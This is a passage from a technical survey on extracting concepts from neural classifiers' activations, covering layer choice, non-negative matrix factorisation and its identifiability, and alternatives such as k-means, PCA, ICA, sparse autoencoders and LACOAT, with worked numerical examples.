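Here every location contributes to the score, so removing a concept from the locations can change the prediction. Akash and colleagues developed their method for this kind of network. It names each concept before the decomposition and then fits the concept's direction to the activations. They tested it by adding the top concepts step by step (insertion) and by removing them (deletion). High scores mean adding concepts restores the prediction and removing them damages it. On ResNet34, a convolutional network,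 predictions from the rebuilt activations always matched the original ones. The insertion score was 0.973 and the deletion score was 0.902.

In a case study on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer that uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, concepts from the patch vectors reportedly reached an accuracy of 0.98 and an insertion score of 0.98, but a deletion score of only 0.02. The concepts described the patches well, but the decision did not depend on the patch vectors because the head reads [CLS].

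The high accuracy and insertion scores may also be weak evidence for the concepts. If the original [CLS] vector stays in place while the patch vectors change, the prediction stays the same whatever the concepts are, so even random patch concepts would score well on both. Only the deletion test would reveal the problem, so anyone who applies a concept method to a new architecture should run it.

Wang, Tan and Wang (2024) had already built a concept method for vision transformers, PACE, in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, so Akash and colleagues are too broad when they reportedly conclude that no existing concept method suits these models. PACE treats each concept as a cloud of patch vectors with a centre and a spread (a Gaussian distribution). It counts each patch in proportion to the final layer's attention weight from [CLS] to that patch, averaged over the attention heads. In a picture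 with 100 patches, a patch with a weight of 0.2 counts as 20 patches. PACE also uses the transformer's predicted label when it fits the concepts, and it compares each picture with a slightly altered copy so that both receive similar explanations. It describes concepts for the whole dataset, for individual pictures and for individual patches.

PACE fits the architecture, but its faithfulness score does not answer the question raised by the deletion test, which is whether removing a concept inside the transformer would change the prediction. The score is the accuracy of a logistic regression that Wang and colleagues train to predict the transformer's label from a picture's concept values. High accuracy shows that the concepts carry information about the prediction, but this is partly because PACE was fitted using the predicted labels. PACE's weighting also depends on attention, which can be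 a poor guide to what a model uses. Its results are therefore compatible with the narrower claim that concepts from patch vectors have not yet been shown to drive a vision transformer's decisions.

One could instead decompose the [CLS] vector of a vision transformer, as COCKATIEL and ClassifSAE do for text. Deleting a concept would then change the head's input. But [CLS] has no position in the image, so finding the regions that express a concept would take another step, such as covering patches one by one.

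### What the last layer still contains

The main risk of using the last layer is that its activations may contain little beyond the class label. Fine-tuning trains a classifier to separate negative reviews from positive ones, but not to distinguish between kinds of negative review. In the extreme case, all the reviews in a class end up with the same activation. The only concepts left to find are then the labels, and an explanation based on them would only restate the classifier's prediction.

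Yu and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on how this develops from layer to layer. They fine-tuned three 12-layer models on film reviews: BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. At each layer they divided the vectors into 400 clusters. They labelled a cluster positive or negative if more than 90% of its tokens came from reviews of that class, and mixed otherwise. Then they took the most influential token of each text and checked whether its vector lay in a cluster of the class that the model had predicted:

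| Layer | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.2% | 17.3% | 8.8% |
| 8 | 4.1% | 92.8% | 15.8% |
| 9 | 31.9% | 99.6% | 32.6% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 92.1% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The share of clusters that belonged to a single class also rose between layers 6 and 12, from 14% to 78% in BERT and from 12% to 95% in RoBERTa. The content of the concepts shifted in the same direction. For one review, the most relevant RoBERTa cluster at the bottom layer contained comparatives and superlatives of both sentiments. At layer 6 it contained mostly negative adjectives and adverbs, and at layer 12 it consisted of the [CLS] vectors of similar sentences.

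Yu and colleagues take the figures above 99% to confirm that their method selects the right vectors. They consider the last layer's concepts the most informative because they agree best with the prediction, but the concepts from a layer that held only the label would agree just as well. The figures also come from training data, which the models had already learned to separate. The sudden jumps are partly due to the 90% rule, which counts a cluster that is 89% negative as mixed.

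Vectors sorted by class may still differ in other ways. Yu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to assign held-out vectors to the 400 clusters. In BERT, its accuracy was 100% at the bottom layer and 68% at the last layer, where the right cluster was among its top five predictions 94% of the time. The clusters are closer together at the last layer, but they have not merged. This is weak evidence of meaningful concepts, however, because the clustering algorithm returns 400 clusters whether or not the data contain 400 natural groups.

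An experiment with beer reviews gives better evidence that meaning survives. Jourdan and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict only whether a beer's overall rating was above 3. They then compared its concepts with annotations in 994 reviews, which marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. With 20 concepts, the best match for appearance had an F1 score of 69.4 out of 100, and the best match for palate had 32.4. They chose the best concept for each aspect on the same reviews, which inflates the scores. Even so, the activations inside the head still partly distinguished passages about colour from passages about taste, although the training label doesn't include that information.

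Their LSTM has one important concept per class, which looks more like collapse. They attribute this to the model's simplicity, but the comparison with RoBERTa is uneven because they used 5 concepts for the LSTM and 20 for RoBERTa.

How closely the last layer's clusters match the classes also depends on the model and the task. When Yu and colleagues prompted Llama-2-chat to classify film reviews without fine-tuning it, only 71% of its most influential last-layer vectors lay in a cluster of the predicted class. On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, 82% of RoBERTa's last-layer clusters belonged to a single class, but none of BERT's did. BERT still got 84% of the answers right, so its last layer must have contained information about the classes, even though none of its clusters were pure enough to pass the 90% rule.

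Le Bail and colleagues trained ClassifSAE separately at every layer of the decoders Pythia-1B, which sorted news stories into four topics, and GPT-J, which detected offensive tweets. They measured how often the classifier kept its prediction when they replaced the activation with its reconstruction from concepts. In both models this share rose from the earlier layers to the later ones, apart from a dip in the middle of GPT-J. They also used a separate model that compares sentences to measure how similar the texts that activate a concept are. This similarity varied irregularly across layers but was generally higher in the upper ones, and GPT-J also had peaks at middle depths.

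These results favour a late cut, but the second measure cannot rule out collapse. In the news task the classes are topics, so a concept that meant no more than "sport" would also collect similar texts. The middle-layer peaks appeared in the task of detecting offensive texts, where "offensive" is not a topic. The two experiments used different models and different datasets, so it is impossible to tell whether the model or the dataset caused the difference. The examples from GPT-J's second-to-last block are more reassuring, because ClassifSAE found separate concepts there within the science and technology class, including one about technology companies and one about cybersecurity and spam.

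A reasonable procedure is to start at the last layer and look at the concepts. If they merely restate the labels, cutting the network a block or two earlier may recover finer distinctions, but makes the head more complicated.

### Which texts, and how much of each

Jourdan and colleagues define an excerpt function that selects what to feed into the encoder, so each row of the activation matrix can represent a full text, a sentence or a clause. They advise against excerpts of one or two words, whose meaning is too unfocused, and their published results use only full texts and sentences. The sentences must have at least six words and end in a full stop. They introduced the minimum length for the beer reviews, where many sentences are too short and simple to express a complex idea.

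Full texts suit concepts about a review's overall mood. But a review of several hundred words may mention the plot, the acting and the music, and its single activation combines all three. A sentence is more likely to contain one idea, so sentences tend to give simpler concepts.

They also create two problems. First, a classifier trained on whole reviews may treat a sentence differently in isolation than in context. "It gets worse", for example, could refer to the film or to the hero's illness. Second, COCKATIEL selects texts by the class of the whole text before cutting them up. A negative review that praises the photography therefore adds a sentence of praise to the negative collection, and the factorisation may return "good photography" as a concept of the negative class. This is not necessarily a mistake, since the importance score can show that the concept hardly matters or counts against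 the class, but a reader who sees only the list of concepts could misunderstand it.

Cutting up texts also provides more data. Poché and colleagues found some of their datasets too small for a satisfactory decomposition, so they kept the original texts and added the pieces between punctuation marks. A sentence with one comma became three examples. The pieces overlap with the originals, so they add less information than the same number of new texts would.

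There is no fixed minimum number of texts. Yu and colleagues found that with fewer than 1,000 texts, the clusters were sparse and did not form clear concepts. Le Bail and colleagues give a range of 10,000 to 100,000 sentences for ClassifSAE.

### One class at a time or all together

COCKATIEL decomposes the activations of one predicted class at a time. ClassifSAE and the experiments by Poché and colleagues use the activations of all classes together and produce a single list of concepts.

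Decomposing each class separately offers some protection against rediscovering the labels. When every text in the matrix has the same predicted class, no concept can represent the difference between classes, so the concepts have to describe what the texts share and how they differ within the class. The texts still differ in how strongly they belong to the class, so some concepts may express that degree instead of a reason for the prediction. COCKATIEL's negative concepts "the worst movie" and "middling movie" could be examples.

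The disadvantage is that concepts are not linked across classes. If the classifier uses "famous director" both for and against a film, the concept may appear twice, with slightly different directions and different names. Each class also adds more concepts to name, so a classifier of ten occupations with 20 concepts each needs 200 names.

A common list avoids this, because each concept has one name and a separate importance score for every class. However, the list may reproduce the classes. Poché and colleagues, for example, decomposed T5+'s activations for short biographies from ten occupations into 20 concepts. The words that most strongly activated one concept were "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel". Another concept had "nurses", "nurse" and "nursing" among its top words, and a third had "photography" and "photographer". Attorney, nurse and photographer are three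 of the ten classes. We can tell from these concepts that the classifier recognises the names of professions, but not what it relies on when a biography leaves the name out.

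## Decomposing the activations with non-negative matrix factorisation

Once the user has chosen the layer, the token and the texts, the activations form a matrix A with one row per text. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates this matrix by UWᵀ, where the r columns of W are the concepts and each row of U holds the concept coefficients of one text. Fel and colleagues, in CRAFT, and Jourdan and colleagues, in COCKATIEL, find both factors by solving the same problem:

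minimise ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F, with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

The squared Frobenius norm ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries, so the objective is half the total squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. The ½ only simplifies the derivatives. The objective does not include the head g, so the factorisation depends only on the activations.

### A small example

Suppose that activations have three entries and that there are two concepts, "tired jokes" with w_1 = (2, 0, 1) and "weak story" with w_2 = (0, 1, 1). Four reviews contain them in different amounts:

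| Review | Tired jokes | Weak story | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 0, 1) |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | (0, 2, 2) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | (2, 1, 2) |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | (4, 1, 3) |

Review 4, for example, is 2 · (2, 0, 1) + 1 · (0, 1, 1) = (4, 1, 3). In practice the user starts with only the last column, and NMF has to find both the concepts and the coefficients.

Explaining a new review is easier, because the concepts are already there. If its activation is a = (3, 1, 2), the user looks for the non-negative u_1 and u_2 that minimise ½‖a − u_1w_1 − u_2w_2‖², a problem known as non-negative least squares. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

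5u_1 + u_2 = 8
u_1 + 2u_2 = 3

The 5 and the 2 are the squared lengths of the concepts, the coefficient 1 is their dot product, and 8 and 3 are their dot products with a. The solution is u_1 = 1.44 and u_2 = 0.78. The rebuilt activation is (2.89, 0.78, 2.22), which leaves a residual of length 0.33, or 9% of the length of a.

The non-negativity constraint made no difference in this example, but it does for the activation (3, 0, 1), where the same method gives u_1 = 1.44 and u_2 = −0.22. Replacing u_2 by zero does not quite give the best solution, because the best value of u_1 then changes to 1.4. Akash and colleagues use the clipped solution as a fast first guess, which they can refine with small gradient steps.

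To find the words behind a concept, COCKATIEL fits the activation using that concept alone. For a = (3, 1, 2), this gives coefficients of 1.6 for "tired jokes" and 1.5 for "weak story", whereas fitting both concepts together gives 1.44 and 0.78. The separate coefficients are higher because the concepts overlap in the third entry, so each accounts for part of what the other would explain in the joint fit. Coefficients from the two calculations are therefore not comparable.

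### Why the result has many zeros

*The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) derives the zeros from the conditions for a minimum. At a solution, every entry of U and W is either zero or at a point where a tiny change would not affect the error. For the activation (3, 0, 1), the error would fall if the "weak story" coefficient could go below zero. The non-negativity constraint stops it at zero, so the concept counts as absent in the explanation. Without the constraint, the coefficient would be −0.22, and a reader would have to interpret a negative amount of the concept.

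Non-negativity also makes the concepts additive, so no concept can cancel what another adds to an entry. Review 1 has a zero in its second entry, so an exact factorisation cannot use any concept with a positive second entry to rebuild that review. Additivity favours concepts that occur as a whole in many texts. Gillis shows the effect on 2,429 photographs of faces, which NMF with 49 components splits into features such as eyes, noses, moustaches and lips.

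Sparse components can be harder to interpret in transformer activations than in photographs of faces. Each entry of a photograph is a pixel, so a component with few non-zero entries is a visible part of the picture. But a single entry of an activation usually has no such meaning, so a sparse column of W may still be impossible to name.

### How a solver finds the factors

Finding the best U and W together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. But with one factor fixed, finding the other is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global one. Most solvers therefore alternate between updating U and updating W. One standard solver is hierarchical alternating least squares (HALS). In the steps below, u_j is the column of U that holds concept j's coefficients for all the texts.

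1. Fill U and W with non-negative starting values.
2. Keep W fixed and update each column of U in turn:
   u_j ← max(0, [A w_j − Σ_{k≠j} (w_k · w_j) u_k] / ‖w_j‖²)
3. Keep U fixed and update each column of W in turn:
   w_j ← max(0, [Aᵀ u_j − Σ_{k≠j} (u_k · u_j) w_k] / ‖u_j‖²)
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error hardly falls any more.

The sum in step 2 removes what the other concepts explain, and the maximum sets negative results to zero. For the new review a = (3, 1, 2), starting from coefficients of 1 and 1, one pass of step 2 gives (8 − 1)/5 = 1.4 and then (3 − 1.4)/2 = 0.8. The next pass gives 1.44 and 0.78, which match the solution to two decimals.

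An older solver instead multiplies each entry by a ratio: U ← U ∘ (AW)/(UWᵀW), where the multiplication ∘ and the division work entry by entry. It is simple to program and never produces negative numbers, but an entry that reaches zero stays at zero. In Gillis's comparison on face photographs and on documents, this solver was slow, and HALS found the best solutions in the available time. Neither solver guarantees the best possible factorisation.

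### Different concepts with the same error

Suppose the collection contained only reviews 3 and 4. The concepts "tired jokes" and "weak story" would rebuild both activations exactly, but so would the two activations themselves if used as concepts. With v_1 = (2, 1, 2) and v_2 = (4, 1, 3), the reviews' coefficients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the error is again zero.

The choice of concept pair affects how a reader interprets the concepts. The new review a has coefficients of 0.11 and 0.67 on v_1 and v_2, instead of 1.44 and 0.78 on the original concepts. Its rebuilt activation is (2.89, 0.78, 2.22) in both cases, so the head returns the same scores, and we cannot tell which pair is right by comparing original and rebuilt predictions. But v_1 mixes tired jokes and weak story equally, and v_2 mixes them two to one, so someone asked to name them might well call both "bad writing".

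The general reason is that for any invertible matrix Q,

UWᵀ = (UQ)(WQ^{−ᵀ})ᵀ

Non-negativity rules out every Q that would put a negative number into either factor. It never rules out reordering or rescaling the concepts. Reordering is harmless, but doubling w_1 halves all its coefficients, so users can compare coefficients between concepts only after scaling the concepts to the same length.

In the example, review 1 contains only tired jokes, and rebuilding it from v_1 and v_2 would require subtracting v_1 from v_2, which the factorisation does not allow. Any valid pair of concepts must be able to produce both pure reviews, 1 and 2, through non-negative combinations. Neither concept can lie beyond w_1 or w_2, because it would then have a negative entry. With all four reviews, the original concepts are therefore the only solution, apart from order and scale.

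Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, describe two conditions of this kind. A matrix U is separable if every concept has at least one text that contains it and no other concept. The weaker condition, called sufficiently scattered, does not need pure texts. It requires that every non-negative vector x with

x_1 + … + x_r ≥ √(r − 1) ‖x‖

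is a non-negative combination of the rows of U, and a further technical requirement excludes borderline cases. Every concept must then be completely absent from some texts. With three concepts, six texts can be enough, if each has one unit of one concept, 0.4 of another and none of the third, and together they cover all the combinations. With two concepts, the condition amounts to separability.

An exact factorisation is unique up to order and scale if r equals the rank of A and both U and W are sufficiently scattered, according to a theorem restated in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024). Adding texts makes U taller, and *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020) notes that a taller matrix is more likely to be sufficiently scattered. More texts do not help with W, which always has one row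 per entry of the activation. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) considers it unlikely that both factors meet the condition in practice. The theorem also requires A to equal UWᵀ exactly, which real activations never do.

It is easier to recognise some cases in which the concepts are not unique. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes a necessary condition that depends on where the zeros are. To see why zeros matter, suppose that every text with concept 1 also contains concept 2. For a small enough ε > 0,

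u_1w_1ᵀ + u_2w_2ᵀ = u_1(w_1 + εw_2)ᵀ + (u_2 − εu_1)w_2ᵀ

Both sides are valid factorisations, but on the right concept 1 has absorbed some of concept 2.

Users can add a preference to the objective, such as a penalty on non-zero entries or on the volume that the concepts enclose. This can single out one solution, though not always the right one. For example, if only reviews 3 and 4 were available, the two mixtures, v_1 and v_2, would enclose the smallest volume.

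Fu and colleagues illustrate mixing in text by comparing two methods that each extracted five topics from 1,683 news articles. A standard topic model without a uniqueness guarantee spread words about the 1998 White House scandal over several topics. A method with such a guarantee produced separate topics for the scandal, a strike at General Motors, the space shuttle, a basketball final and a school shooting.

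### CRAFT's recursive step and its human studies

Concepts can also be mixed because the network has merged them before the layer whose activations the user reads. Fel and colleagues designed CRAFT with this problem in mind. They take random crops of the images that the model assigns to one class and factorise the crops' activations into 25 concepts. If a concept is hard to understand, they select the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorise their activations at an earlier layer into sub-concepts.

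They tested this step on 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 who didn't. In one task, participants saw five crops and had to find the one that came from a different concept. With the original concepts, the experts were right 70.2% of the time and the non-experts 61.1%. With sub-concepts, the figures rose to 74.8% and 67.0%, but only the increase for non-experts was statistically significant. In another task, participants saw a crop and judged whether it fitted better with its concept or its sub-concept. Both groups chose the sub-concept about three times out of four.

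This is decent evidence that sub-concepts look more coherent than the concepts they came from, but weaker evidence that going back to an earlier layer helps, because any smaller group of similar crops may look more coherent. Splitting the concept again at the same layer would have been a useful comparison.

A separate experiment tested whether CRAFT's explanations helped people predict a classifier's decisions. Participants studied five images with predictions and explanations, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without explanations, and did this three times. The utility score divides their average accuracy by that of people who had trained without explanations:

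| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps for single images | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best of six attribution methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped people predict the decisions of the husky classifier, which had a known bias. After the third session they predicted 95.5% of its decisions correctly, against 62.9% without explanations. On leaves, CRAFT had only a tiny advantage over attribution methods, and on foxes the concepts made people's predictions worse. With only 22 to 32 people in each concept group, small differences between the scores mean little.

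COCKATIEL leaves out the recursive step, which would be awkward to apply in a transformer because the hidden vectors of earlier layers contain negative numbers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), work on network activations has largely moved to semi-NMF, which keeps U non-negative but allows negative entries in W. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies semi-NMF to activations inside the layers of language models.

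### Choosing the number of concepts

The user has to set the number of concepts, r, in advance. They cannot choose it by minimising the reconstruction error alone, because the lowest achievable error never rises when r increases. It helps to look for the point where extra concepts stop reducing the error much. In the four-review example, one concept leaves 12% of the total squared length of the activations unexplained and two leave nothing unexplained, so a third would be useless. Real activations rarely show such a clear break.

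Gillis lists three common approaches to choosing r: trying several values, looking at how quickly the singular values of the data matrix decay, and asking experts how many components to expect. The user can also cross-validate by hiding some entries of A and checking how well the factorisation predicts them at each r. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) proposes a criterion based on how much the residual depends on the starting values.

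Jourdan and colleagues' test on annotated beer reviews shows how much r can matter. They ran it with 10 concepts as well as 20, and the best match for each aspect scored as follows:

| Aspect | F1 with 10 concepts | F1 with 20 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 59.7 | 69.4 |
| Aroma | 38.9 | 37.7 |
| Palate | 32.5 | 32.4 |
| Taste | 50.9 | 48.4 |

Doubling r from 10 to 20 clearly helped with appearance but not with the rest, even though 20 concepts give twice as many chances of a good match. Someone has to name every concept, so it makes sense to start with about 10, increase r as long as this produces new, distinct concepts, and stop when the added concepts are fragments of earlier ones.

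Trying several values of r, the number of concepts, takes little compute because the user can store the activations and repeat only the factorisation. One pass of the solver takes a number of operations proportional to n × p × r, which is about 150 million for 10,000 sentences, activations of 768 entries and 20 concepts. Jourdan and colleagues say that changing the number of concepts takes a few minutes on a GPU.

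### Starting values and the threshold for "present"

Solvers stop at a solution that may not be the best, so the starting values can affect the result. Langville, Meyer and colleagues (2014) point out in *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that good starting values can improve both speed and accuracy. The simplest choice is random numbers, preferably with several runs so that the user can keep the one with the lowest error. Other choices are the centres of clusters in the data or a selection of the activations.

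A popular alternative, NNDSVD, starts from the singular value decomposition, which gives the best approximation without the non-negativity constraint. Each of its components is the product of two vectors with positive and negative entries. NNDSVD multiplies the positive parts of the two vectors together, does the same for the negative parts with their signs reversed, and keeps the larger product. An exact decomposition gives the same starting point every time, so repeated runs return the same concepts. This is convenient but hides whether other concepts fit equally well, so a user who wants to check that needs random starts too.

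After the factorisation, every excerpt has a coefficient for every concept, and many are small but not zero. COCKATIEL counts a concept as present in an excerpt when the coefficient is among the highest 10% for that concept. Jourdan and colleagues chose this threshold because it gave accurate and readable explanations in practice. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the concepts, which is arbitrary. But it marks every concept as present in a tenth of the excerpts, however common the concept actually is. With 5,000 excerpts, that is 500 per concept, so a complaint that occurs in 100 excerpts gets 400 false examples, and one that occurs in 2,000 loses 1,500 real ones. A histogram of the coefficients can show whether a different threshold would be more natural.

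### Signs of a poor factorisation

Duplicate concepts usually mean that r is too large. The clearest sign is two columns of W that point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Concepts with different directions can also have similar top texts, so comparing the columns of U helps too. Duplicates split one idea's coefficient between two concepts, which can make both look unimportant. Reducing r is the first thing to try.

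A concept with a high coefficient in every text often represents the average activation. NMF does not subtract the average, so some concept has to account for it. When all the texts come from one predicted class, this concept may mean little more than "negative review". It also makes the other concepts ambiguous, because every text that contains any of them also contains this one, as in the equation with ε above.

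*Nonnegative Factorization and The Maximum Edge Biclique Problem* (2008) warns that HALS can set a whole column to zero, which leaves fewer concepts than the user asked for. This can happen when the starting values are much too large for the data, so Gillis recommends rescaling them before the first step.

A high residual means that the concepts miss much of what the activations contain. The usual measure is ‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F / ‖A‖²_F, the share of the squared length left unexplained. Computing it for each text as well can reveal a group of texts that none of the concepts fit, which a low average can hide. If a new text has a much larger residual than the texts used for the factorisation, its coefficients are a poor summary of its activation.

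Even when the residual is low, the rebuilt activation can lead to a different prediction. In the example, the residual of the new review is (0.11, 0.22, −0.22). A head with weights (1, 2, −2) and a constant of −0.5 would give the original activation a score of 0.5 and the rebuilt one a score of −0.5, which reverses the decision if the threshold is zero. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found such failures in an image classifier. When they replaced the activations of correctly classified images with CRAFT's reconstructions, accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%.

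Their remedy is to add the head to the objective:

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F + λ · KL(softmax g(A) ‖ softmax g(UWᵀ))

The KL divergence measures how much the class probabilities from the rebuilt activations differ from the original ones, and λ sets the weight of this term. With the term included, the reconstructions kept the accuracy at 100% in every class tested. However, the fitting then partly causes the agreement between the two sets of predictions, so it is better to check that agreement on texts not used in the factorisation.

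## Other ways to find the concepts

NMF is one of several ways to split an activation matrix A into concepts W and coefficients U. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods all minimise the same reconstruction error,

‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F

and differ in what they allow U and W to be. Statisticians call this dictionary learning. W is a dictionary of directions, and U describes each activation in terms of its entries.

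| Method | Constraint | Description of one text |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise zero | exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | WᵀW = I, so the concepts are perpendicular and have length one | positive or negative amounts of every concept |
| NMF | U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0 | amounts that can only add up |
| Sparse autoencoder | a network computes U from A, with at most K non-zero entries per text | a few concepts from a long list |

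Without a constraint, infinitely many pairs of U and W would fit equally well, so the choice of constraint largely determines what a concept looks like. Each constraint also causes a typical fault.

### K-means

K-means starts with r provisional centres. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The final centres are the concepts. ACE, a method by Ghorbani and colleagues, finds concepts this way from the activations of image segments.

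The rebuilt activation is the nearest centre. Because a centre is an average of real activations, the head's input is usually close to its training inputs. But this method can assign only one concept to each text. In the previous section's example, review 1 complains only about tired jokes, review 2 only about a weak story, and reviews 3 and 4 about both. One of the two best ways to split these reviews into two clusters puts reviews 1, 3 and 4 together. Review 3 then gets the same explanation as review 1, although review 1 doesn't complain about the story. Splitting texts into sentences reduces this problem.

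### PCA and SVD

PCA subtracts the average activation μ and finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The coefficients of a text are u = Wᵀ(a − μ). The singular value decomposition (SVD) does the same without subtracting the average. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other set of r directions gives a lower reconstruction error than the SVD, and the same holds for PCA once the average is subtracted.

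The directions are often hard to interpret. For the four reviews, SVD returns roughly v_1 = (0.72, 0.28, 0.64) and v_2 = (0.61, −0.69, −0.39), which rebuild all the activations exactly:

| Review | Complaints | Coefficient on v_1 | Coefficient on v_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | jokes | 2.07 | 0.83 |
| 2 | story (twice as strong) | 1.83 | −2.16 |
| 3 | both | 2.99 | −0.25 |

The first direction measures roughly how much a review complains, and the second measures whether it complains about the jokes rather than the story. Review 3 complains about both, so its second coefficient is close to zero, as it would be for a review that complained about neither. A reader has to combine the two numbers to tell what a review complains about.

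Fel and colleagues describe two more faults of PCA. It looks for variation, so it can miss a concept that every example shares, such as the dog's head in pictures of dogs. If every negative review expressed the same amount of disappointment, PCA would leave disappointment in the average and return no concept for it. PCA's reconstructed activations can also contain negative values for a layer that ends in a ReLU. The classifier head never received such activations during training, so its response to them may be meaningless.

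Fel and colleagues compared PCA, K-means and NMF on the last layers of three image networks, using 16,000 images for each of ten classes. To measure instability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the images and checked how much the directions changed. The results for each network were:

| Measure | Network | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
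| Relative reconstruction error | ResNet50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Relative reconstruction error | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero | EfficientNetV2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero | ResNet50 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero | MobileNetV2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Instability | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
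| Instability | ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Instability | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

NMF's error was only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than PCA's, and its concepts were much more stable. These results helped make NMF the usual choice for image networks. They are less informative about transformers, whose activations usually contain negative numbers. The table also doesn't include the next two methods.

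### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) was designed to separate mixed signals, such as two voices recorded by two microphones. It first subtracts the average and rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. It then rotates the axes until the coefficients are as statistically independent as possible. Mixtures of independent signals tend to look more bell-shaped than the signals themselves, so the algorithm searches for directions in which the coefficients are far from a bell curve. Poché and colleagues write the result as

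u = B(a − μ), a ≈ B⁺u + μ

where B is the matrix that ICA learns and B⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. Explaining a new text therefore takes one matrix multiplication, whereas NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem.

ICA accepts negative activations and needs little tuning, but it doesn't set coefficients to zero. Every text therefore contains a little of every concept, and the user has to choose a threshold for counting a concept as present. The sign of a concept is also arbitrary, since reversing both the direction and its coefficients gives the same reconstruction. ICA also assumes that concepts are independent, which is doubtful for reviews. Films with a weak story often have flat characters too, and ICA may merge these complaints or split them unnaturally.

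### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder that computes the concept coefficients and a decoder that rebuilds the activation:

u = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)
â = W_dec u + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the concepts. The function σ sets most coefficients to zero. In the popular TopK version, it keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. An older version instead penalizes the sum of the coefficients in the training loss.

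The SAE can have more concepts than the activation has entries, while PCA and ICA cannot. An activation of 768 numbers has room for only 768 perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones. If a network stores ideas along nearly perpendicular directions and each text uses only a few of them, an SAE can in principle separate them. Le Bail and colleagues gave their SAEs twice as many units as the activation has entries and let ten be active at a time.

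A large dictionary is harder to train. With 4,096 entries per activation and 8,192 units, the weights come to 67 million numbers. Some units stop responding to any input ("dead" units), and the standard remedies need tuning. Poché and colleagues reset dead units during training and found this step very sensitive to its settings. With a small dataset, units can also become active for a large part of the data. This happened to some units in Le Bail and colleagues' SAE, which was trained on the same sentences many times.

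The concepts are also not unique. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different concepts. It also notes that one idea can split across many units. If three units represent "bad acting", a reader may underestimate how much acting matters, because each unit accounts for only part of its effect.

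### LACOAT

The methods above can work with one vector per text. LACOAT, by Yu and colleagues, clusters the vectors of individual words as well as those of [CLS], and explains one prediction at a time:

1. Run the training texts through the classifier and collect the vectors at the chosen layer.
2. Treat each vector as its own cluster, then keep merging the two clusters that are cheapest to merge until the chosen number remains (400 for film reviews).
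3. Train a logistic regression to predict a vector's cluster.
4. Score the tokens of a new text with Integrated Gradients and keep the highest-scoring ones that together make up half of the total.
5. Assign each of these tokens to a cluster with the logistic regression, and show the words or sentences in that cluster as the explanation.

The cost of a merge in step 2 is the amount by which it increases the total squared distance between vectors and their cluster centres. For clusters of n_1 and n_2 vectors with centres c_1 and c_2, this is

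n_1n_2/(n_1 + n_2) · ‖c_1 − c_2‖²

At equal distances, small clusters therefore merge before large ones. The procedure uses no random starting values, so it returns the same clusters every time.

It also uses a lot of memory. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022), which used the same clustering, reports that 200,000 vectors of 768 numbers require around 400 gigabytes. The vectors take up less than one gigabyte, but the algorithm compares them in pairs, so ten times as many vectors need roughly a hundred times as much memory. Yu and colleagues mention K-means as a less demanding substitute, though it works best when clusters are round and similar in size. There is also no reliable rule for choosing the number of clusters. Sajjad and colleagues tried two standard criteria without success and settled on 1,000 by inspection.

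The logistic regression also adds errors, and at BERT's last layer it assigned about a third of held-out vectors to the wrong concept. Because [CLS] is the only influential token at that layer, each text gets a single concept, as with K-means. LACOAT can give a text several concepts only at earlier layers, where several words influence the prediction.

### Concepts that connect two layers

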